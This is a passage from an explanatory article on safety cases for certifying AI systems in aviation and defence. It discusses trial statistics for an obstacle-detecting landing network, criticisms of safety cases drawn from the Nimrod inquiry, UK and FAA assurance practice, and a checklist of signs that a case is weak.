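The authority and the developer should settle the test rules before anyone sees a result. Suppose the network misses one vehicle in its 598 approaches. A test designed from the start to allow one miss would need 947 approaches to support the same limit, so the developer offers to fly another 349. That extension would give the network two chances to pass. A network that misses exactly 1 vehicle in 200 has a 5% chance of passing each test on its own, but about a 7.6% chance if the developer can switch from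 the first to the second. The authority could allow for this by requiring a longer extension, provided both sides agree on it beforehand.

### Criticisms of safety cases and the replies

Critics object that developers write safety cases to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. This practice contributed to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case for this type of aircraft had widely assumed that it was safe anyway.

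Defenders reply that a written argument at least gives opponents something to attack, and that reviewers can search for defeaters. This is true if the reviewers are independent and can delay approval. The framework from Kapusta and colleagues is weak on this point because developers set the rules by which stakeholders review and accept the case. A programme under pressure could choose sympathetic reviewers.

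Another criticism is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. If each of the four claims in the landing case had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true could be as low as 80%. Even this figure would mean little, because the 95% for the trials comes from statistics, whereas any number for "the two teams thought of every important situation" would be a guess. JSP 936 avoids a single score and requires confidence in proportion to how much people rely on the system. That is probably better, although two officials could judge the same case differently. They can still calculate what happens if a particular assumption fails, as with rain.

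Reviewers may also lack the expertise to notice such an assumption. When the UK directive appeared in November 2024, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles. The directive requires teams to bring in outside help if they lack enough expertise, but that help may be hard to find. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends equipping the ministry to be an "intelligent customer" of AI, and treats this as a remaining gap in procurement.

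The FAA accepts that it cannot rely on its conventional experience, and has hired a chief adviser and several certification specialists for AI. Outside specialists can check the calculations, but the official who accepts the risk has to understand the main assumptions. The developer should be able to explain those assumptions on one page.

Decisions made project by project can be inconsistent. One authority might demand 598 trials for a landing network while another accepts 299 for a similar one. The safety continuum justifies some of these differences. The FAA hopes to reduce the others by generalising from several issue papers, and shared argument patterns would make cases easier to compare, but neither measure sets a common threshold. Until one exists, an authority could publish short summaries of its decisions that omit applicants' confidential data, so that later applicants could see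 what it had accepted and why.

### Signs of a weak case

A reviewer with little time can look for the following:

- The main claim has no limits. "The landing function is safe" does not name a site, the weather or a version of the software.
- The evidence belongs to something else, such as an earlier version of the network or the model before its conversion for the aircraft's computer.
- A requirement is ambiguous. In the example from Imrie and colleagues, one requirement gives 0.1 as the probability that the vehicle avoids hitting the obstacle. Read literally, this would allow a collision on nine missions out of ten, though they presumably mean at most one in ten.
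- Two safeguards count as independent, but the case does not discuss what could disable both.
- An assumption has no owner, and nobody will check it in service.
- The limit on misses equals the result of the trials, which suggests that someone chose it afterwards.
- The case records no objections, or its own author closed them all.
- An objection led to new wording but to no new evidence, design change or restriction.

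The reviewer can also ask the developer which single finding would make them withdraw the main claim. For the landing aircraft, a good answer would be that both the network and the scanner missed a vehicle in dry weather. A developer who cannot name such a finding has probably not examined the argument closely.
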